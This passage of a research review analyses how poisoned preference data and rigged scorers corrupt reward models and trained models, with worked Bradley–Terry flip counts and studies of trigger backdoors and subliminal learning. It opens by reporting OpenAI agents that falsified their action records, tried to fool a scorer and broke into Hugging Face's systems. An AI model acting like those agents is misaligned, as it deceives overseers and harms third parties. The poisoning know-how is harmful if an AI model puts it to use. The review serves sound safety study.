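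The agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their actions. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They may have had both motives, since they also copied private benchmark files.

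The agents replaced the stored copy of a software environment for CyberGym, another security benchmark, with one they controlled. If a test had loaded it, an agent could have taken over its own target and passed, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. METR found falsified records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small trials of the technique. It also found that the agents had not discovered a general way past the scorer by 13 July. Neither OpenAI nor METR reported that these efforts changed a score.

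This evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule this out.

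### One false pass, two possible causes

The agents at OpenAI tried to raise their own scores. A third party who rigs a scorer may instead want a particular company's model to win or a dangerous model to pass a safety test. The developer may be unable to tell from the results which of these was the aim.

Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 programming tasks, but the scorer reports 450. The model may have changed the results of 150 tasks it failed, or someone may have altered the scorer beforehand to pass them. In both cases, the developer sees a score of 90 percent and the same tasks marked as passed.

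The difference matters when the developer tests another model. If the first model cheated, an honest model that solves 300 tasks will score 60 percent. If someone rigged the scorer for every model, the honest model will score 90 percent too, and the matching scores will make the result look more reliable. If the scorer favours only one model, as in Tong and colleagues' attack, the honest model will score 60 percent and appear much worse than the favoured model, even if the two are equally good.

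The logs may also differ, because a model that cheats usually leaves some trace of what it did unless it has falsified the record. If a third party tampered with the scorer, the logs show only a model making an honest attempt and failing. A search for cheating could miss this, particularly if the reviewers trust the recorded result. CAISI tells its reviewer models whether each attempt succeeded, so they would receive a corrupt scorer's errors. A reviewer with the intended solution might still detect that the answer was wrong.

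A third party could also combine the two by leaving a weakness in the scoring code for models to find. The logs would then show a model cheating, and the developer might blame the model without investigating who wrote the scoring code.

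## How poisoned preferences change a reward model

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so someone without access to its code or weights can still corrupt it by changing the pairs. How much harm each change does depends on how training turns comparisons into numbers.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items by comparing them two at a time. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

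P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 to about 95 percent. Turning the formula around gives the meaning of the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P / (1 − P) is the odds that an annotator prefers A to B, so the gap is the log of those odds.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, summed over all the pairs:

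Loss = −Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose n pairs each compare a safe response with an unsafe one, annotators chose the safe response in k of them, and the reward model gives every pair the same score gap d (safe minus unsafe). The loss is −k ln σ(d) − (n − k) ln σ(−d), and its slope is nσ(d) − k. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at σ(d) = k/n, so the fitted gap equals the log odds that annotators chose the safe response, ln(k/(n − k)), whether or not anyone has tampered with the labels.

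The preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged. A developer can therefore interpret a reward of 4 only by comparing it with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

DPO minimises the same loss but replaces r with β ln(π/μ), where π is the probability of a response under the policy, μ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. Several of the experiments below use DPO, so they show how poisoned preferences change this implicit reward but don't measure a reward model directly.

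### Why a few flips are enough in a narrow category

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, and 200 of them concern requests to read someone else's private messages. Honest annotators prefer the safe response in 190 of the 200 pairs, so the fitted gap is ln(190/10), or about 2.94.

An attacker now flips 120 of the 200 labels at random. On average, 114 of the flips fall on pairs the safe response had won and 6 on pairs it had lost. The safe response now wins 190 − 114 + 6 = 82 pairs, or 41 percent, and the gap is ln(82/118), or about −0.36. The reward model now scores the unsafe response higher, although the attacker changed only 0.12 percent of the data.

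An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do the same with fewer.

| Change | Share of the original data | Safe response wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10 chosen flips | 0.01% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 91 chosen flips | 0.091% | 49.5% | −0.02 |
| 120 random flips | 0.12% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 120 chosen flips | 0.12% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 181 inserted pairs favouring the unsafe response | 0.181% | 49.9% | −0.01 |

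The first ten chosen flips remove a quarter of the gap, because log odds change fastest when nearly all the annotators agree. Inserting new pairs takes about twice as many changes as flipping existing ones, because each flip removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

On 100,000 honestly labeled test pairs in the same proportions, the reward model would agree with 10 of the 200 labels instead of 190, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.18 percentage points.

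This calculation assumes that the model learns from the 200 pairs in isolation. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all its data, so it generalises from one category to another. Thousands of honestly labelled pairs about other kinds of private information might lead it to score the safe response higher here too, which would weaken the attack. The flipped labels might also lower its rewards for refusals in general, which would spread the damage and make it easier to notice.

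### Forms of attack

Attackers differ in what they can change, and this largely determines what a reviewer might see.

| Attack | Access needed | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Permission to label pairs or edit labels | Genuine text, but labels that look wrong on a careful reading |
| Inserted pairs | A way to add prompts, responses and labels | Repeated phrases, or preferred responses with odd content |
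| Pairs whose labels look correct | A way to submit responses, and knowledge of part of the reward model | Very little, because honest annotators choose the attacker's response |
| Dishonest training platform | Control of the software or service that trains the model | Nothing in the developer's own copy of the data |

Researchers had tried several of these attacks by 2024. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) planted a backdoor in the reward model by adding a secret word to prompts and marking harmful responses as preferred. *RLHFPoison* (2024) flipped labels to make models write longer answers. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) inserted preference pairs that changed a model's attitude to a chosen subject, and *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) studied label flipping and its effects on models trained afterwards. *GREAT* (Dutta,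 Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this early work and concludes that poisoning rates of 1 to 5 percent were enough to steer a model's behaviour.

### A platform that alters its users' data

Many developers train reward models with other people's software. TRL, an open-source library for this purpose, had more than 8 million downloads by January 2025. Entezami and Naseh (2025) tested what a malicious platform could do in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. Their platform searches each user's preference data for one topic and flips the labels on some or all of the matching pairs. It doesn't change data that doesn't include the topic, so someone who tried the platform on an unrelated task would find nothing wrong.

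In the experiment, the user wants to reduce hate speech and supplies 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. A quarter of the pairs contain hate speech. Entezami and Naseh trained two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, as reward models and measured their accuracy on the dataset's test pairs.

| Labels flipped within the topic | Poisoning rate overall | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
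|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

For both models, the largest drop comes between 50 and 75 percent, as the Bradley–Terry calculation predicts, because random flips reverse the majority within a topic only when they cover more than half of it. The match may be partly luck, since the study gives one figure for each setting and GPT-2's accuracy twice rose slightly when the platform flipped more labels. Both reward models were also poor before the attack, given that guessing would score 50 percent.

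Entezami and Naseh also found that the corrupted models generally gave higher rewards than the clean ones to 1,284 test examples related to hate speech, and they infer that these models had become more likely to encourage it. That inference is weak because a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero, so one model can score every response higher than another model does without ranking the responses differently. The difference in reward between a hateful and a harmless response to the same prompt would have been a better measure.

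The study's poisoning rates are far above the 0.12 percent in the example, and all of its models had fewer than a billion parameters. The experiment shows that a platform could carry out the attack, but it gives little evidence of how few flips the attack would need on a large reward model.

### Preferences that change with a trigger

An attacker who can edit prompts as well as labels can confine the damage to prompts that contain a trigger. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared how easily 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, learn a preference that depends on a trigger through DPO.

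Their first attack promotes a subject. They altered 3 percent of HH-RLHF by adding a short, ordinary question to the prompt as a trigger and having GPT-4o-mini insert a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the preferred response. They then measured how much more often, on triggered prompts, the poisoned model mentioned the subject than a clean model did.

Averaged over the four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90 for Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 7.95 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78.27 at 14 billion and 54.03 at 32 billion. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

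The results come from one trained model for each subject, and they depended heavily on the choice of trigger. Llama-3 8B mentioned Tesla 5.61 points more often with the standard trigger, but 96.57 points more often when the trigger was an odd word that didn't fit the rest of the prompt. A low figure may therefore mean only that the attacker picked a poor trigger.

The second attack makes responses worse. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Fu and colleagues added the trigger to 5 percent of the data and swapped the labels there, so that the response with the lower score on one of these qualities was marked as preferred. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality, where a swapped label is hard to spot. On triggered prompts, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, while honesty fell by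 at most 12. These results depend on the reliability of ArmoRM, another reward model, which scored the responses.

In a further test on Llama-2 7B, a version of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs gave little protection, with average damage of 28.59 points compared with 29.96 for ordinary DPO. The method was built for random errors, so there is little reason to expect it to resist errors that all push the model in the same direction.

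Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate. Their formulas suggest that the lowest poisoning rates have little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change behaviour. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, the formula is ln f = 143.37r − 7.41, where f is the share of responses that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate (assuming a natural logarithm, which fits the reported results). It predicts mentions in 0.06 percent of responses with no poison, 0.07 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, and 4.5 percent at a rate of 3 percent.

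The backdoor could also respond to triggers that the attacker never used. In one test, every prompt stated the current year, and the poisoned pairs used 2024 and 2025 while the clean ones used 2022 and 2023. Llama-3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which were not in the preference data, it was 28 and 32. Finding every poisoned prompt would therefore not identify every trigger.

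In GREAT, Dutta and colleagues exploited this kind of generalisation with a trigger that users might supply without knowing it. They trained models to comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. They used GPT-4.1 to help write more than 5,000 angry sentences, then added a representative sample of them to violent prompts in HH-RLHF and flipped the labels to favour the harmful response.

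The models were then tested on angry sentences that had not appeared in training. Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 71.7 percent of these requests after training with a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and to 85.6 percent with a rate of 10 percent. Each figure has a reported margin of less than one percentage point.

Only part of this effect comes from teaching the model about anger. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the same model using one rare word as the trigger, as Rando and Tramèr had done. That version gave harmful answers to 47.8 and 51.2 percent of the angry requests at the two rates, although its poisoned pairs did not use anger as a trigger. Using angry sentences as the trigger therefore added about 24 points at the lower rate and 34 at the higher one. All versions of the model also gave harmful answers to normal inputs 23 to 28 percent of the time.

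The attack also worked with a separate reward model. When Dutta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B with PPO, the model gave harmful answers to 65.5 percent of the new angry requests at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and to 75.4 percent at a rate of 10 percent.

### Pairs whose labels look correct

All the attacks described so far leave at least some labels that an honest annotator would dispute. BadReward, an attack on image generators presented in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by letting honest annotators choose between pairs of images that the attacker submits.

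Each poisoned pair contains a plainly worse image and a good one with tiny changes that people can hardly see. Many image reward models use a ready-made encoder to turn pictures into lists of numbers, and the changes make the good image's numbers resemble those of a different picture. For example, annotators might see a good photograph of a chief executive, while the reward model receives numbers close to those for a bald one. The annotators correctly choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to favour baldness when a prompt mentions a chief executive.

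Duan and colleagues tested six such associations by adding poisoned pairs at a rate of 2 percent to a public dataset of 44,900 comparisons. They trained two kinds of reward model, CLIP-RM and ImageReward, and measured how often each preferred an image with the attacker's feature to one without it. The rate ranged from 8 to 56 percent for clean models and from 88 to 100 percent for poisoned ones. For example, poisoning raised the rate at which ImageReward preferred bloody pictures of traffic accidents from 7.8 to 89.8 percent. Another association changed which skin colour the reward models favoured in pictures of attractive women, so the method can also introduce a social bias.

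Duan and colleagues checked whether the labels would look right by showing 120 of the pairs to three annotators each. Collectively, the annotators favoured the altered image in 110 pairs (91.67 percent) and flagged only one pair as suspicious. New annotators asked to check the labels would therefore confirm most of the poisoned ones.

The attacker needs to know which encoder the reward model uses and be able to submit images for annotation. The first condition is realistic for open systems, because developers often use public encoders, but it may not hold for a company that keeps its encoder secret. The experiments involve only images, so they don't show that someone could make an equally invisible change to a written response, where the annotator can read every altered word.

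Training with a poisoned reward model did not always corrupt the image generator. Both poisoned reward models strongly preferred cats in an anime style, but after reinforcement learning Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced them in only 1.95 percent of its images, probably because it had generated such images too rarely for training to reinforce them.

### How many pairs an attacker needs

The experiments suggest that poisoning a few percent of the data can be enough, but a theoretical result seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who inserts pairs so that training produces a particular target policy. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. For RLHF with single responses, they prove that the attacker never needs more than about

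(λ‖w‖² + 2N‖w‖) / ξ

inserted pairs. N is the number of honest pairs, w is the set of weights that would produce the target policy, ‖w‖ is its length, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. If ‖w‖ is 1 and the penalty is small, the formula gives roughly 7.2 inserted pairs for every honest one. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is more than 700,000.

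This is an upper bound, so it shows that this many pairs are enough, but the attacker may need fewer. The study's only lower bound is for DPO, and it subtracts N from another quantity. When the honest dataset is large, the bound is negative and rules nothing out, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, say the study shows that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset, but the theorems don't prove this.

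Even so, some attacks probably need that many. In the earlier example, 181 inserted pairs were enough to reverse the honest majority on one behaviour. If honest annotators had the same 95 percent majority throughout the dataset, reversing it everywhere would take more than 90,000 inserted pairs. The number needed depends on how many honest pairs concern the behaviour the attacker wants to change, so the size of the whole dataset matters only if the attacker wants to change everything.

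The theory and the experiments differ mainly in the scope of the attacker's goal. In the theory, the attacker wants the policy to match a target across all prompts, so every honest pair that disagrees with the target counteracts the attack. In POISONBENCH and GREAT, the attacker wants one behaviour on prompts with a trigger, and few honest pairs combine that trigger with the opposite preference. Honest pairs can counteract this attack only through generalisation from similar prompts without the trigger.

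Nika and colleagues' reward model has a fixed set of features, so it must treat triggered and ordinary prompts alike if none of those features distinguishes the trigger. A neural network, by contrast, can learn the distinction from the poisoned data. The criteria for a successful attack also differ. The theory requires a close match to the target policy, whereas an experiment may count an attack as successful if the model misbehaves on 70 percent of triggered prompts.

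Some assumptions in the theory favour the attacker, who knows the whole training setup and can find a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. These assumptions can't explain why the theory's numbers are so large.

Theory and experiment also differ on which training method is more vulnerable. Nika and colleagues' analysis suggests that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target is far from the starting policy, though the comparison relies on the same lower bound and is uninformative when the honest dataset is large. Dutta and colleagues found DPO slightly more vulnerable. With Gemma 2B and a poisoning rate of 1 percent, their attack succeeded on 61.7 percent of new angry requests after DPO and 57.3 percent after PPO.

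Yang and colleagues found a simpler way to count the label flips needed. In the Bradley–Terry example, a pair that the safe response won contributes σ(d) − 1 to the slope of the loss, and the same pair contributes σ(d) after a flip. Each flip therefore raises the slope by 1, whatever the gap. At the target gap of −0.36, the slope of the loss on the original labels is 200 × 0.41 − 190 = −108, so 108 well-chosen flips bring it to zero and have the same effect as the 120 random ones.

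Yang and colleagues prove the general version for DPO with a simple class of policies. Each flip adds a fixed vector of length at most 2β to the gradient, which is the slope in many dimensions. If the loss on the honest data has gradient g at the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips to reach the target exactly. Since g is the sum of contributions from all the honest pairs, its length usually grows with the amount of data that disagrees with the target.

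The attacker may be unable to reach this minimum, because they can flip only existing pairs, whose vectors may not add up to the required total. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. An attack is harder when each pair has a small effect and the pairs push in different directions. A developer could use these conditions to show that a dataset is safe from attacks toward a particular target, but only for this class of policies and only after choosing which target to check.

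Yang and colleagues tested two methods for finding which preference labels to flip, using real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The tests were small, with 7 flips among 50 pairs (14 percent) in one and 10 among 401 (2.5 percent) in another. In the smaller test, both methods found all seven flips, and training on the altered labels moved the policy away from the clean one and close to the target. But they had created each target by choosing the flips first, so a solution always existed. The tests don't show how often an attacker who starts with a harmful target could reach it by flipping labels on existing pairs.

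## How a corrupted reward changes the trained model and its successors

Users interact with the policy trained against a reward model, not with the reward model itself. That training can turn a slight preference in the reward model's scores into a frequent behaviour.

### From a small bonus to a common behaviour

RLHF raises the average reward but penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started from. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

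Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / μ(y))

The sums run over all possible responses y. Here r(y) is the reward, μ(y) is the response's probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the starting model and positive otherwise.

To find the maximum, define another policy

π*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

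where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

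Suppose someone corrupts the reward model so that it adds a bonus δ to every response showing a certain behaviour. The bonus multiplies the odds of that behaviour by exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the uncorrupted reward doesn't depend on the behaviour, and the starting model shows it in 0.1 percent of responses, the best policy shows it in about 13 percent.

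| Bonus δ, with β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.75 | 1,808 | 64% | 0.18% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |

Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the behaviour from 13 to 96 percent of responses, and so does halving β.

The same formula shows how much the flipped labels in the private-messages example could change the policy. After 120 random flips, the reward model scored the unsafe response only 0.36 higher than the safe one, as if 59 percent of annotators had preferred it. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of choosing the unsafe response over the safe one by almost 40. A policy that initially chose the unsafe response 1 percent of the time would choose it more than a quarter of the time at the optimum.

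Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-64 sampling, the model writes 64 responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. However large the bonus for a behaviour, the behaviour can be selected only if it appears in at least one of the 64 responses. If it appears in 0.1 percent of responses on average, its chance of being selected is at most 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 percent. In training, a larger bonus keeps increasing the odds of the behaviour.

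### Why training stops short of the optimum

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training runs for a limited number of steps, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs the policy produces.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the policy write several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With eight responses per prompt, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1 percent of responses will appear in about one group in 125. A behaviour that occurs in one response in a million will appear in about one group in 125,000, and a training run may end before the policy has produced it once.

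GRPO also divides each response's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the size of the bonus cancels out, so a tiny bonus reinforces the behaviour as strongly as a large one. In practice the responses usually differ in quality too, and those differences can outweigh a small bonus.

Duan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 by reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO and reward models poisoned at a rate of 2 percent. Before training, the model produced five of the attacker's six chosen features in 1.6 to 9.4 percent of relevant images. Afterward, it produced them in 65 to 93 percent. The sixth feature, cats in an anime style, had not appeared in any of 256 images before training and remained rare. DPO, which doesn't need the model to produce the feature itself, raised the share of anime-style cats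 to 16 percent.

Reinforcement learning also took longer than poisoned fine-tuning to make the features more common. When the researchers trained the generator directly on poisoned images, every feature was more common than in the clean model after the first 128 of 768 images. Reinforcement learning worked more gradually because it gave the generator no examples to copy, so the effect of a small reward advantage had to accumulate over many updates.

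### Two weak attacks that work together

The importance of the starting point may also explain why poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned preferences each failed alone under PPO but succeeded together in the two-stage attack by Sanderson and colleagues.

The fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals made the attack succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but clean preference training then suppressed the backdoor. Duan and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning also gradually weakened a fine-tuning attack that made Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker.

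Flipping 5 percent of the preference pairs probably failed on its own because a cleanly fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests nearly every time. PPO would rarely have a harmful response to reinforce, even if the reward model favoured one. A model with poisoned fine-tuning already complies when the trigger is present, so the corrupted reward only has to preserve that behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results with DPO. In DPO the poisoned pairs supply the harmful response, and flipping enough pairs worked even with clean fine-tuning data. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B.

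| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two effects additive under DPO and conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5 percent between the stages works better than using it all at one. The budget is hard to interpret because it adds percentages of two different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. Still, the results show that a few poisoned examples at one stage can reduce the number an attacker needs at the next.

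The PPO results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, the combined attack failed completely on Qwen3 1.7B and succeeded only on the larger models. But a caption lists Qwen3 1.7B as the target of a set of successful PPO attacks, so it is unclear which model that set describes.

The attacks also worked together only when they used the same trigger. In a test on Llama-3 8B, the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, as two independent attackers would. After DPO, responses to prompts without a trigger received an average score of 1.14 from a clean reward model. The preference trigger lowered the average to −5.23, while the fine-tuning trigger lowered it only to 0.44. After PPO, neither trigger had much effect, although the poisoning rates were lower than in the main experiment. The threat therefore comes mainly from one attacker with access to both stages, or from attackers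 who cooperate.

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their main experiment cannot establish this, because the models that kept the backdoor had received only poisoned preference training. A three-stage experiment on Llama-3 8B tests the claim more directly and gives evidence against it. Clean DPO after poisoned fine-tuning suppressed most of the backdoor, and subsequent PPO with a poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, survived into PPO with a poisoned reward model.

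Safety checks made one stage at a time can all be accurate and still miss a backdoor that depends on two datasets. Only a test of the model trained on both datasets could reveal the backdoor, and the result would no longer be valid if the developer later changed either one.

### Rewards that a program checks

Using a rule to check each response, instead of learning the reward from preferences, leaves no preference labels to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues argue on this basis that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning. But GRPO also works with a learned reward model, and Duan and colleagues used it that way to corrupt their image generators.

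An attacker can corrupt training that uses a verifiable reward without touching the program that checks the answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds poisoned prompts to the training data. Each one joins a checkable problem to a harmful request so that a response that complies can still earn the reward, while one that refuses earns nothing. The checker correctly confirms the solution to the problem, but training reinforces the whole response, including its compliance with the harmful request.

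| What the attacker alters | RLHF with a reward model | RLVR with a checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Exposed | Not used |
| Training prompts | Exposed | Exposed |
| Reference answers or tests | Not normally used | Exposed |
| The computers that run the training | Exposed | Exposed |

The two studies are compatible because Sanderson and colleagues considered the preference labels, while Guo and colleagues attacked through the prompts. Roesner and Kohno's insecure programming tests suggest how an attacker might also use the tests.

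Guo and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science or programming problems. They added 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 clean ones, or about 1.5 to 2.4 percent of the total. When the trigger was present, models trained on clean data gave harmful responses 11 to 26 percent of the time and poisoned models did so 61 to 76 percent of the time, an average increase of about 54 percentage points. They report an average safety loss of 73 percent, which these results do not support. Without the trigger, the safety scores of poisoned and clean models differed by no more than 0.6 points.

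The attack relies on the same amplification that the formula describes. Safety training makes harmful responses rare but doesn't eliminate them, and Guo and colleagues found that they still appear with enough sampling. Reinforcement learning makes these rare responses more common when they earn a reward. The paper's training objective also has no KL penalty, so it doesn't directly limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

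The researchers compared this attack with poisoned fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B. Fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning, but it produced a narrower backdoor. On types of harmful task absent from the poisoned data, the attack success rate was 38.9 percent for the model fine-tuned with 200 examples and 81.9 percent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Two methods designed to remove or suppress backdoors cut the success rate of the fine-tuned backdoor from 78.8 percent to less than 30, but reduced that of the reinforcement-learning backdoor only from 68.9 percent to about 60.

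To get this persistence, an attacker would have to use a conspicuous trigger made up of lengthy instructions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to detect than the short phrases used in fine-tuning attacks. An auditor has a reasonable chance of noticing the trigger by reading the training prompts, but no chance by examining only the checking program.

### When the behaviour outgrows its condition

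A corrupted reward can also change a model's responses to prompts where the reward was never applied. The best-documented case was accidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why several generations of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". OpenAI trained it with a reward that favoured playful language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company later audited, this reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same tasks. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

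The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. They remained much rarer there because they had started from a lower level. OpenAI believes the behaviour then spread through a loop in which the models wrote responses containing creatures, some of these responses became fine-tuning data, and training on them reinforced the behaviour.

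OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause of the problem. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4 wasn't using that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

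This case shows that a narrow reward can change the behaviour of a large commercial model and its successor far outside the intended condition. The behaviour that spread was a harmless verbal tic, and a dangerous one might not spread as easily. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread, in which models that had learned to cheat for reward went on to misbehave more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone could use it to do damage by leaving a loophole in a scorer, without choosing the damage in advance.

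### What a successor can inherit from generated data

OpenAI could search the training data for the goblins because they left visible traces. A trait is harder to find when it passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments, published in 2025, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers then tended to name owls as its favourite animal.

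In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviours closer to those of a corrupted model could spread in this way. They trained a teacher based on Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher. The sequences contained no names or French, but the student answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and none with male names. It also did so for 20.2 percent of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

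They also steered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game. Student models trained on 100,000 number sequences from this steered model tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, averaged over three runs. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent, and students of teachers without the cheating tendency did so in at most 7.3 percent.

These two students trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, not just on the token it chose. Published datasets don't normally include those probabilities. In another experiment, where a teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function, a student learned part of the function from the probabilities and none of it from the chosen tokens alone. In one case, however, ordinary text was enough, and students trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated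 questions improved their own counting accuracy from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent.

The effect also depends on the training method. All of these students were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was weak when this set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 number sequences and usually six runs for each setting.

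The effect also depended on the model seeing the same standing instructions in training and in use. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, students of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the instructions matched. When the researchers removed the instructions, the figure was 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't contradict this finding. The original experiments did find the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, but they used an OpenAI service whose training method is not public.

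Subliminal learning is also much weaker between different families of models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test with one million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, while one built on Llama-3.1-8B did so in only a few percent. The paper reports one run for each setting. It also cites other work in which traits passed between families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

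A corrupted model is therefore most likely to pass on a trait invisibly when a developer uses its output to train another version of the same base model with LoRA. This is a common and inexpensive way to build a specialised assistant. Filtering the data for the unwanted behaviour would not help, because the data do not contain it. Starting from a different base model would help considerably, at least when the data consist of numbers.

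### One reward model, many trained models

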